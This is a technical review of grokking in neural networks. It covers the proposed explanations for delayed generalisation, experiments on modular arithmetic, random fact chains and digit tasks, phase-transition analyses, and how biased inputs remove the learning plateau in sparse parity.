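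The theory also doesn't predict how a model uses the circle or imply that every point on it has a meaning. It assigns positions only to words, and a smooth curve drawn through those positions is an interpolation. In Wikipedia embeddings, individual dates fill the gaps between the months. Gupta and colleagues looked for similar points between the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B's internal states, using tens of thousands of web page excerpts. The states clustered around the seven days, and the arcs between them were largely empty.

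## Grokking outside algebraic tasks

Grokking means generalising long after fitting the training examples. That definition doesn't involve circles or waves, so grokking could occur on tasks where the Fourier mechanism does not. Transformers grok a task built from random facts under ordinary training settings. For images, film reviews and molecules, researchers had to create the delay by changing the network's initial weights.

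### The first comparison of operations

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on tables for about a dozen operations, most of them modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the table's entries. In their best-known run, the network learned division from half of the table's entries. It fitted those entries within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million steps to get the rest right.

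The operations that give the same answer when x and y swap places tended to need less data than similar operations that don't. For example, addition needed less than subtraction, and x² + xy + y² needed less than x² + xy + y² + x. Power and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the architecture, because a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs. Comparing addition with subtraction also leaves the shift symmetry in place, since raising x by 1 raises both x + y and x − y by 1.

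Two other rules depart further from a group operation. One is x/y when y is odd and x − y when y is even, so shifting x has a different effect in the two halves of the table, but the network still generalised. The other is x³ + xy² + y, on which the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Gromov's networks later failed on the same rule. A network that never generalises has no delay to measure, so this failure doesn't show that grokking requires symmetry.

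The amount of data had a clearer effect on the delay. For all the operations that the network could learn, long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that worked. With more data, accuracy on the training and test entries rose together. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table for permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median training time by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing 5% would make training five to eight times as long.

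### Proposed causes

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights, called the weight norm. Above a certain norm w_c, a network can fit the training examples in many ways, most of which fail on new examples. Solutions that generalise lie near w_c. A network that starts with larger weights first finds a nearby solution that only memorises. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, then slowly moves it towards w_c. The number of steps this takes is roughly

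t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ)

where w₀ is the starting norm, η the learning rate and γ the strength of the weight decay. If the weights start at twice the right size and η is 0.0003, the formula gives about 2,300 steps for γ = 1 and 77,000 for γ = 0.03. In transformers that learned modular addition, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to γ over about two orders of magnitude. When Liu and colleagues held the norm fixed at 0.8 times its usual starting value, the delay almost disappeared.

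Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a small network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm was rising, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that a network's output f can be nearly linear in its weights w for small changes:

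f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

While this approximation holds, training is "lazy". The network behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed by the random starting weights w₀. If those features suit the task poorly, the network can fit the training examples but generalises only later, once larger changes to the weights have produced new features. Multiplying the output by a large constant α prolongs the lazy stage, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data.

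Kumar and colleagues tested this on a task with no group table. The inputs were D Gaussian numbers, and the target was half the square of their projection onto one hidden direction. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that adapts its features needs only on the order of D. When the number of examples was between the two, the network grokked, and raising α lengthened the delay. The task is still symmetric, however, because any rotation that leaves the hidden direction in place changes neither the target nor the distribution of inputs.

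Changing α also distinguishes between the two explanations, because it affects laziness without changing the starting weight norm. A small enough α removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition. This favours the feature-based explanation, although Kumar and colleagues say they don't fully understand grokking with the adaptive optimizers that most researchers use. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

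Symmetry in the network itself may also matter here. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, studied models that approximate a table of numbers by sums of products. A large model could be lazy in this sense when the factors in each product had separate weights, but it had no such lazy limit when the factors shared weights.

In 2023 Vikrant Varma and co-authors proposed that grokking results from competition between two circuits. A memorising circuit forms first, but a generalising circuit can fit the same data with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. This explanation requires a rule that the network can store with smaller weights than it needs to memorise the examples.

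Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, reproduced the sudden jump without a neural network. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training examples exactly by kernel regression, which uses fixed features.
2. Measure which directions in the input affect the model's answer most.
3. Rescale the inputs to emphasise those directions, and fit again.

For arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. Training error was zero in every round, so a fall in training error can't explain the jump. Gradient descent on the weights can't explain it either. While test accuracy was flat, the feature matrix gradually became circulant, like the idealised month matrix for word embeddings. When Mallinar and colleagues gave ordinary kernel regression random circulant features from the start, it learned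 the task easily. But circulant features reflect the shift symmetry of modular arithmetic, so a less symmetric task would need different ones.

None of these explanations requires an exact symmetry. Each predicts a delay under conditions that a task without symmetry could also meet:

| Explanation | When a task without symmetry should show a delay |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | The weights start too large and shrink slowly |
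| Lazy to rich training | The starting features suit the task badly, and the network changes them slowly |
| Competing circuits | A general rule takes less storage than the examples but forms more slowly |
| Feature learning alone | The model has to build useful features in several rounds before they affect its accuracy |

### Images, film reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues looked for the delay in more ordinary data. They trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits instead of the usual 60,000, and multiplied its starting weights by a constant. The network quickly fitted the training images, but its test accuracy rose much later. They also induced weaker delays with film reviews and molecules. With 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the normal size, a network fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000. With 200 molecules and starting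 weights three times the normal size, the error on new molecules dropped after about 10,000 steps.

When the weights started at their normal size, none of the three networks grokked. With the full review and molecule datasets, there was also no range of weight norms in which a network could fit the training data but do badly on unseen data. These experiments show that delayed generalization can occur without an algebraic rule, but not that it is common in practice.

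Kumar and colleagues then removed the delay on handwritten digits by changing only α, while keeping the enlarged starting weights. This is evidence that the induced delay on images has the same cause as the delay on modular addition. If so, large starting weights matter because they make training lazy.

The difference between digits and addition tables probably comes from how much a network has to learn about its inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that a good representation raises accuracy from 95% to 100% on digits, but from chance to 100% on an addition table. Raw images of similar digits are already near each other, whereas random embeddings place 5 no closer to 6 than to 80. The delay is thus dramatic in symmetric toy tasks partly because the network starts with symbols that carry no information about how they are related.

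### Chaining random facts

The best evidence that grokking occurs without symmetry comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). They generated a random network of facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 of 200 possible relations, each linking it to another entity chosen at random. They trained a transformer to complete these single facts and some two-step facts. For instance, if Ann's teacher is Ben and Ben's birthplace is Cork, then the birthplace of Ann's teacher is Cork. A random network like this almost certainly has no symmetry, meaning that any relabelling would change the network.

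Wang and colleagues used a standard eight-layer transformer with ordinary weight decay and reported no change to the starting weights. The network fitted the training facts after about 14,000 steps, when it answered at most 9.2% of the unseen two-step questions correctly. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. The delay arose without being induced, but the training was unusually long. At their batch size of 512, the network went through the data more than 1,000 times.

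As in modular addition, the delay shrank with more data. Wang and colleagues describe the training set by the ratio of two-step facts to single facts, which was 7.2 in this run. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made no difference, so they argue that the distribution of the data matters rather than its size. But each single fact can start about 19 two-step facts, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of the possible two-step facts and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. The ratio is therefore much like the share of the table used for training in Power's experiments.

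Wang and colleagues used activation patching to see how the network worked. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the intermediate entity, Ben in the example. The upper layers then looked up the second fact. The intermediate entity was present before grokking but had little influence on the answer. The second lookup formed during the long delay.

The competing-circuits explanation accounts for this well. A memorising circuit has to store all the single facts and all the two-step facts in the training set, which comes to 8.2 items per single fact when the ratio of two-step to single facts is 7.2. The generalising circuit stores each single fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones. Its advantage grows as the ratio rises, so the network should generalise sooner, and it did. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay. However,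 the number of stored facts is only a rough measure of a circuit's efficiency, and these experiments don't rule out the lazy-to-rich explanation.

The second copy also explains why the network never learned to chain some facts, even after 2 million training steps. It saw 5% of the single facts only on their own, never as part of a two-step fact, so training did not push it to store them in the upper layers. A network that groks can therefore learn a narrower rule than its designers intended. Grokking still occurred in this task, and perhaps the competition between circuits did too, but the algorithm has nothing in common with adding angles.

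### Digits and the Collatz rule

The long delay also appears under ordinary settings when a transformer reads and writes digits. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz rule, which halves an even number n and replaces an odd one with 3n + 1. Every network in the main comparison fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. Networks trained on enough different numbers generalised at about the same time as they fitted the training set, but when there were fewer, accuracy on new numbers rose over tens of thousands of steps or never reached 90%.

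The network needed about 400 examples to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. Carrying explains most of the difference. To calculate 3n + 1, the network has to triple each digit and add a carry of 0, 1 or 2 from the digit to its right. The incoming carry never affects the outgoing one in base 6, but it sometimes does in base 8, so a small change in the last digit can affect digits far to the left. For example, tripling the digit 5 in base 8 gives 15, which passes on a carry of 1, but an incoming carry of 1 raises the total to 16 and the outgoing carry to 2.

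Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would need fewer examples, and all six bases followed this pattern. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, bases divisible by 5 needed fewer examples instead. The rule is the same in every base, so how long the delay lasts at a given amount of data depends on the base as well as the rule.

Another experiment supports the feature-based explanations. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze the part of a trained network that reads the number and trained a new part to write the answer, using only 1,000 examples. The new part reached 96% accuracy, compared with 27% when the frozen part had random weights. The features learned during the long delay evidently made up for the shortage of data.

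### Pretraining of language models

It is less clear whether large language models grok while they learn from general text. Liu and colleagues reported they had not yet seen clear signs of it. They suggested the best representation of language may be much messier than that of an addition table. They also noted that a pretrained model learning a new task doesn't have to build its representations from scratch.

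How often training data repeats probably matters too. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because the errors on training and new examples then fall together. A language model is typically trained on most of its text only a few times, so it has less opportunity to fit the text long before it generalises. Some facts and documents recur often enough for delayed generalisation to be possible, but a test would have to track the model's accuracy on those separately.

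*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses statistics based on the Poisson distribution to look for sudden changes in small language models. But an abrupt improvement during pretraining is grokking only if the model had already fitted the relevant training text.

### Two studies of task symmetry

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, give symmetry a larger role than the other explanations do. They propose that grokking has three stages:

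1. **Memorisation.** The network fits its training examples.
2. **Symmetry acquisition.** Its answers begin to respect the symmetries of the task, and it generalises.
3. **Geometric organisation.** Its embeddings settle into a simple shape, such as a circle.

The experiments tested this on three kinds of task. In modular arithmetic, they measured whether the network gave matching answers for x + y and y + x, and for (x + y) + z and x + (y + z). In the second task, the network predicted the shortest distance between two points on a graph. If B lies on a shortest path from A to C, the distances from A to B and from B to C should add up to the distance from A to C. In the third, the network compared people by attributes such as age, and its answers should be transitive.

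In 20 runs of each task, networks whose answers violated these rules by less than a threshold reliably had perfect test accuracy. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network that answers every question correctly satisfies the rules automatically. Hwang and Park also added a penalty for violations, which sped up generalisation in all three kinds of task, by up to a factor of 100 in modular addition trained on 80% of the pairs without weight decay. But the penalty may also give the network information about answers missing from the training data. In that experiment, swapping x and y would reveal about four-fifths of them.

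Their definition of symmetry is also unusually broad. Swapping x and y is a symmetry in the usual sense, because it changes the inputs but not the answer. The rule about distances is a consistency condition that holds in every connected graph, including random ones that any relabelling of the nodes would change. Transitivity likewise holds for any ranking. The experiments therefore support the idea that networks generalise as their answers become consistent, but they don't show that grokking depends on exact symmetry.

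The order of the last two stages is also uncertain. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) reported that in modular addition, structure appeared in the embeddings at the same time as the network generalised. Hwang and Park place the structure after generalisation, though they allow that it can form before it becomes visible.

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried to remove the delay by building knowledge of the task into the network. One change forced the transformer's internal state to have length 1 at every layer and limited the size of its output scores. The network then had to encode information in directions, which suits a method that adds angles. The table shows how many passes through the data the networks needed to generalise, averaged over 10 runs each.

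| Task | Standard network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Multiplication modulo 113 | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Combining permutations of five objects | 39,900 (8 runs succeeded) | No run succeeded |

Accuracy on training and test pairs now rose together for addition and multiplication. The constrained networks still used waves, since keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of their accuracy. A second change, making the attention layer weigh all its inputs equally, also removed the delay in modular addition, but it didn't noticeably speed up learning to combine permutations.

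On permutations, the constrained networks memorised the training pairs but stayed near chance on the rest for 100,000 passes. Yildirim concludes that a constraint helps only if it matches the symmetry of the task, and that no single constraint is likely to speed up learning on data as varied as language. The first conclusion fits the results, but permutations are only one contrasting task. The permutation table is also no less symmetric than the addition table, because combining every input with a fixed permutation still changes the answers in a known way. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of symmetry and doesn't include a task without any.

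Ordinary training settings also had a large effect. Raising the learning rate sixfold cut the standard network's time on addition from 54,160 passes to 7,800. The second conclusion is less certain, because Yildirim cites earlier work in which a similar constraint made language models train 4 to 20 times faster. That speedup presumably has a different cause, since predicting text has no matching circular symmetry.

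### Is grokking a phase transition?

To show that grokking is a phase transition in the physical sense, researchers need to vary the size of the system and find that the change becomes sharper as the size grows. Many studies use only one size. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues drew phase diagrams of learning rate against weight decay, with regions where networks generalised quickly, grokked, memorised or failed to learn at all. They also predicted that addition becomes learnable when about 40% of the data is used for training. Experimental results matched this prediction, but only for addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the one range they reported.

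Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, also used a single size, p = 53, to test the hypothesis that the length of the delay depends exponentially on a drop in free energy, a quantity that combines a network's error and complexity. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. The delay varied in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, did measure how sharp the change is, but they related sharpness to the length of the delay. One of their two settings was a parity task with an induced delay.

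*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) presents a theory of grokking in simplified two-layer networks on algorithmic tasks. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions*, the model has two competing minima, one for memorising and one for generalising. The network switches to the generalising minimum when that minimum becomes more stable, much as water freezes when ice becomes the more stable phase.

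Four studies from 2026 go further and use several sizes:

- **March.** *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) uses the modulus p as the size. It checks whether curves for different values of p cross at one point and whether fluctuations keep growing with p, as they would at a true transition. The results strongly favour a transition over a smooth change, but leave its type and exponents open.
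- **April.** *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) fits scaling laws to modular addition and to XOR, the parity of two bits. One of its exponents is an average over the periods before and after the jump, so it doesn't describe a single critical point.
- **May.** *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights. It tests only three strengths of weight decay at each size, and describes this as too few for a full analysis.
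- **October.** *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) measures five critical exponents for modular addition. They differ by 1.2% to 9.7% from values calculated with a version of the renormalization group.

The October study measures sharpening most directly. It trains many networks at each of seven moduli and records when each network first reaches 50% test accuracy. The relative spread of these times shrinks as the modulus p grows, following a power law. This is good evidence of scaling within modular addition. The measured exponents closely match the calculated ones, but universality in the physicist's sense would require another task to have the same exponents.

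The studies also differ on the type of transition. Rubin and colleagues describe a first-order transition, in which the system jumps between two separate states. The October study uses critical exponents, which normally describe a continuous transition. Both could be right for different networks and training conditions, in which case grokking would include more than one kind of transition.

The March and October tests would be difficult to extend to ordinary data because they use p as the size, and a collection of photographs or text has no equivalent number. The October study justifies using p on the grounds that, because of the shift symmetry, the answer depends only on a position on a circle with p steps. Researchers could instead use the number of weights, as the May study did, or the number of training examples, but they would first have to find an ordinary task on which networks grok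 without special preparation.

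## Sparse parity under randomly shifted inputs

Barak and colleagues found that networks can also grok sparse parity when trained on a small, fixed set of examples. But sparse parity is better known for the long plateau in error that precedes success even when every example is new. This plateau depends on a symmetry in the inputs, which is that every string of bits is equally likely. Theorists have worked out much of what happens without this symmetry. When only a few bits matter, randomly changing how often each bit is +1 can largely remove the plateau.

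### Why balanced bits give no early signal

With bits written as +1 and −1, the answer y is the product of the k hidden bits. If every string is equally likely and k is at least 2, no hidden bit tends to agree with y, so checking each bit for agreement with the answer can't reveal the hidden ones. Flipping one hidden bit x₂ in every string reverses the sign of y but leaves another hidden bit x₁ unchanged, and the new strings are as common as the old ones. The average of x₁y therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero.

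The same argument works for the product of any set of bits except the hidden set, because we can flip a bit that belongs to only one of the two sets. This is why finding only some of the hidden bits doesn't help.

About 20 random examples are usually enough to identify 3 hidden bits out of 50, because they rule out all but one of the 19,600 possible choices. Without noise, a computer can find the hidden bits quickly by solving a system of linear equations. But gradient descent learns from averages over examples. With a constant level of noise, the number of computational steps it needs grows as a power of the number of bits n, and the exponent rises in proportion to k, the number of hidden bits.

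### Progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues found that ordinary training comes close to this limit. They tested 15 network designs on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two to four hidden bits. In every case, the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials for at least one learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger exponent on larger problems.

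The networks weren't searching at random. A random search sometimes succeeds early by luck, but no network succeeded early in a million trials of one setting. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

The early signal comes from the network's nonlinearity. A neuron that outputs max(x₁ + … + xₙ, 0) is active only when +1s outnumber −1s. Flipping a bit can switch it on or off, so the symmetry argument no longer gives a gradient of exactly zero. Apart from its sign, the gradient for bit i is the average of xᵢy, counted as zero whenever the neuron is inactive. With 31 bits, four of them hidden, its size is about 0.0025 for a hidden bit and 0.0003 for any other. Detecting the difference takes on the order of 100,000 examples.

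In general, the difference shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1). Gradient descent accumulates this small difference over many steps. Barak and colleagues could see this progress while the error still looked flat by tracking how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

Flatness can be a problem even when no barrier separates the model from a solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies an idealised model that learns the parity of all n bits. A path of decreasing error leads away from the saddle point the paper analyses, but the saddle becomes flatter as n grows.

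### The effect of a bias

Now suppose that the bits are still independent but each has mean μ, so it is +1 with probability (1 + μ)/2. This breaks the flip symmetry of the inputs but not of the parity rule. The covariance between a bit and the answer is then easy to calculate:

1. The answer is a product of k independent bits, so its mean is μ^k.
2. If xⱼ is a hidden bit, then xⱼ² = 1. The product xⱼy therefore contains only the other k − 1 hidden bits, and its mean is μ^(k−1).
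3. The covariance is μ^(k−1) − μ × μ^k, which equals μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²).
4. If xⱼ is not a hidden bit, it is independent of the answer, and the covariance is zero.

| Hidden bits | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.0015 |

When μ = 0.5 and k = 3, about 500 examples are enough for the covariance of a hidden bit to be five times the random error in measuring it. When k = 10, this takes about 9 million examples. The total number of bits hardly matters, because adding irrelevant bits doesn't shrink the covariance.

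Ignoring constant factors, the signal from biased bits, μ^(k−1), exceeds the signal from balanced bits, n^(−(k−1)/2), when μ is larger than 1/√n. For 10,000 bits this threshold is 0.01, at which each bit is +1 about 50.5% of the time. Below the threshold, the plateau should look much as it does with balanced bits. A small bias therefore resembles a weak uniform field in an Ising magnet, which removes the transition but leaves behaviour that looks much like one.

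Networks can learn sparse parity faster by repeating a small set of examples than by using a large one. One possible reason is that the bits in a small sample are never perfectly balanced. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) tested this by giving a continuous supply of new examples the same imbalances as a sample of 16,384, which had only a minor effect. Imbalances in a sample of that size are very small, typically about 0.008, which for three hidden bits gives a covariance of only about 0.00006.

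### Staircase functions

The structure of the target can also provide an early signal. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied staircase functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

On balanced bits, a network can learn x₁ first because that bit correlates with the answer. Once the network responds to x₁, the second term provides a signal for x₂, and the third then does the same for x₃. How hard a function is to learn depends on its leap, roughly the largest number of new bits the network has to find at once. This staircase has a leap of 1, while a parity of k bits has a leap of k.

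A bias turns parity into a staircase. Writing each bit as its mean plus a deviation, xᵢ = μ + zᵢ, gives

x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + μ(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃

The single-bit terms let a network find each hidden bit separately. Subtracting the mean from every input, a common preprocessing step, doesn't make the task hard again, because the z's already have mean zero.

If every input had the same known bias, this would also rule out the kind of hardness proof that Abbe and Boix-Adserà gave for adding ±1 inputs modulo 8. That proof relies on secretly reversing some of the inputs' signs. Balanced inputs look the same after such a reversal, but the averages of biased inputs would reveal which signs had changed.

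### Smoothed analysis

No fixed bias makes every target easy. For any choice of means μᵢ, the product of the deviations xᵢ − μᵢ over the hidden bits is a target as uninformative as parity on balanced bits. To get a general result, one therefore has to fix the target first and then choose the bias at random.

This approach comes from smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001 to explain why some algorithms do well in practice despite very bad worst cases. *Learning and smoothed analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) applied it to learning from random examples. An adversary chooses the target and the approximate mean of each bit, but each mean then shifts by a random amount between −c and c. The learner must succeed for most shifts. The justification is that whoever determines the target is unlikely to have coordinated precisely with whoever determines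 the data.

Their example is a parity in which each bit has mean 1/√2 or −1/√2. After rescaling the bits to have mean 0 and variance 1, every subset of the k hidden bits has a correlation of size 2^(−k/2) with the answer, which is about 0.03 for k = 10. They also proved that for any bounded function, under most random shifts, if a small set of bits has a large correlation with the answer, then all its subsets have fairly large correlations too.

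A simple algorithm can therefore build the important sets one bit at a time, keeping those whose correlation is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues used it to learn decision trees and a class of logical formulas in polynomial time. But the algorithm is not a neural network, and the result doesn't show that gradient descent would find the same sets.

They also considered a distribution in which every bit is balanced overall, but the probability that a bit is 1 varies from example to example, much as long emails contain more of the words in a dictionary than short ones do. Suppose this probability is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4, and write the bits as ±1 again. With three hidden bits, the covariance with the answer is 0.083 for a hidden bit and 0.0125 for any other. This distribution stays the same if every bit flips at once, but changes if only one bit flips. The absence of an early signal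 therefore depends on the distribution staying the same when individual bits flip, and ordinary variation between examples can break this symmetry.

### A theorem for Gaussian inputs

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved results of this kind for gradient-based training. Their main theorem concerns single-index models, in which the answer depends on one hidden direction:

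y = f(w·x) + noise

Here x is a list of d Gaussian numbers, w is an unknown unit vector, and f is a function of one variable. Kumar and colleagues induced grokking on a task of this form, in which the target is half the square of a projection.

Without a shift, the difficulty depends on the information exponent of f. Any f with finite variance is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z and are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The information exponent, I, is the lowest degree above zero that appears in this sum. Gerard Ben Arous and co-authors had shown that stochastic gradient descent with a new example at each step needs about d examples if I is 1 or 2, and about d^(I−1) if I is larger, ignoring logarithms. For d = 1,000, an exponent of 4 requires about a billion examples, compared with about a thousand for an exponent of 1 or 2.

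Cornacchia and colleagues add a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 to the mean of each input. Along the hidden direction, these shifts combine into a single random number μ, and the target becomes f(z + μ). If f(z) = z³ − 3z, for example,

f(z + μ) = μ³ + 3μ²z + 3μ(z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z)

The shift has created a linear term, 3μ²z, so the exponent falls from 3 to 1. The theorem shows that the linear term is rarely very small. It makes three assumptions:

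- For a standard Gaussian z, f(z) has mean 0 and variance 1.
- f is Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds some constant L.
- f is noticeably curved somewhere. For some point c between −1 and 1 and some positive ε and δ, the slope changes by more than ε between c − s and c + s, for every s between δ/2 and δ.

Let F(μ) be the coefficient of the linear term, which is the average of z × f(z + μ). Then, for any small enough λ,

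P(|F(μ)| ≤ λ) ≤ exp(−C (log 1/λ)^(3/2))

where C is positive and depends only on ε, δ and L. The cubic in the example grows too fast to satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but Cornacchia and colleagues note that they could relax this condition considerably.

The proof uses the fact that F(μ) is also the average slope of f around μ. Because f is curved, this average can't be close to zero for every μ. F is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it, and an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be very close to zero only on a small set.

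If f is known, the training procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a random vector θ of length 1. In many dimensions it is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to w, where the gradient is weakest.
2. Take one gradient step using a large batch of shifted inputs, and rescale θ to length 1. The linear term gives θ a substantial component along w.
3. Continue with ordinary stochastic gradient descent on unshifted inputs.

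With on the order of d(log d)² examples, θ aligns almost perfectly with w as d grows. The probability of success can be made as close to one half as desired, but can't be guaranteed to be higher because θ starts on the wrong side of the sphere half the time. A similar result holds when f is unknown and the model is a small ReLU network. The network needs about d² log d examples to find the direction and d³ to approximate f as well.

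This is strong evidence that hard single-index targets are exceptional, but weaker evidence about ordinary training. The procedure uses both shifted and unshifted inputs, and the researchers explain that the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that standard gradient descent on shifted data will work, because the shift along θ changes as θ does. They describe the perturbation as small, but the shift in each input is typically as large as that input's standard deviation. Their bound extends to smaller shifts, but with a worse constant.

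The result is compatible with the Gaussian universality theorems, which compare inputs with matching means and covariances, whereas a shift changes the means.

### A theorem for functions of a few bits

For bits, Cornacchia and colleagues choose each mean at random between −η and η, where η is at most 3/4. The target can be any function of k of the d bits, including parity, as long as k stays fixed while d grows. They train a two-layer ReLU network one layer at a time:

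1. **Find the relevant bits.** The first-layer weights start at zero. One gradient step on about d² examples makes each weight proportional to its bit's covariance with the answer. They use a special loss function to obtain exactly this gradient. The weights for irrelevant bits stay close to zero.
2. **Separate the patterns.** Every neuron now computes nearly the same weighted sum of the relevant bits, but with a different random threshold. Because the means are random, the 2^k possible patterns of the relevant bits almost always give different sums.
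3. **Fit the answers.** Only the second layer trains from here on. By combining neurons with different thresholds, it can assign the right answer to each sum.

Ignoring logarithms and constant factors, the network reaches an error of ε with about d/(εη^(k+1)) neurons and 1/(ε⁴η^(2(k+1))) training steps. The probability of failure shrinks as a power of ε. The number of examples in the first step grows as d² for every function, while the hardest functions of k balanced bits require about d^(k−1) examples.

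An experiment tested more ordinary training, with both layers learning together under a squared loss. The target was x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆. On 50 balanced bits, the error fell quickly at first and then plateaued, because x₁ is the only bit that correlates with the target. As η increased from 0 to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the plateaus faded, and training time grew more slowly with the number of bits, which went up to 175. The theorem's special training procedure is therefore probably unnecessary, although this target is easier than a pure parity of six bits.

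### Parities that remain hard

A random shift helps much less when the parity depends on many bits. With η = 0.5, the number of training steps includes a factor 1/η^(2(k+1)), which is 256 for k = 3 and about 4 million for k = 10. The probability guarantee also weakens as k grows. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that the rescaled covariance of a relevant bit falls below a fraction ε of its typical size with probability at most about ε^(1/k). For k = 10, ε must be around 10⁻¹⁰ to reduce this bound to 10%.

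If the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to the length of the string, the signal from a fixed bias below 1 shrinks exponentially. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that gradient methods with finite precision can't learn such parities from balanced bits in polynomial time. It also cites Amit Daniely and Eran Malach's 2020 proof that networks can learn them under one imbalanced distribution. Unlike independent random shifts, however, that distribution gives information about which bits are relevant.

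Real tasks such as language processing and writing programs might also contain parity-like subtasks, which require a search over combinations. Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent they do. The raw inputs to these tasks are rarely balanced and independent, but a subtask might depend on intermediate quantities that are. The theorems about random shifts don't cover that case. They also assume that the inputs are independent, which words and pixels are not.

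The plateau therefore depends on the symmetry when k is small and the bias is moderate, but when k is large, learning can still be very slow even without exact symmetry.

### Smooth scaling from many parities

As large language models grow, their average loss seems to fall smoothly, roughly as a power of their size. This pattern is called a neural scaling law. Yet some abilities appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many sudden steps. They suppose that a model has to learn many separate skills or facts, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first.

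If the k-th quantum is useful in a share of examples proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and each one reduces the loss by the same amount where it is useful, the loss that remains after n quanta is proportional to

(n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the loss falls with model size N as N^(−α). If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, the loss falls with dataset size D as D^(−α/(α+1)).

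They tested this with 500 sparse parity tasks in one dataset. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 other bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which 3 of the other bits have the parity the network must predict. The tasks' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell approximately as predicted.

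The sudden steps come from parity on balanced bits, but the power law doesn't require sudden steps. Suppose the loss on each task falls gradually, following the same curve g(pt), where p is the task's frequency and t is the training time. The total loss is still proportional to t^(−α/(α+1)) for any g that falls fast enough. Biasing the 100 bits should therefore smooth the individual steps without changing this exponent. For the same reason, a smooth scaling law in a language model isn't evidence that it learns individual tasks suddenly.

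### The evidence in language models

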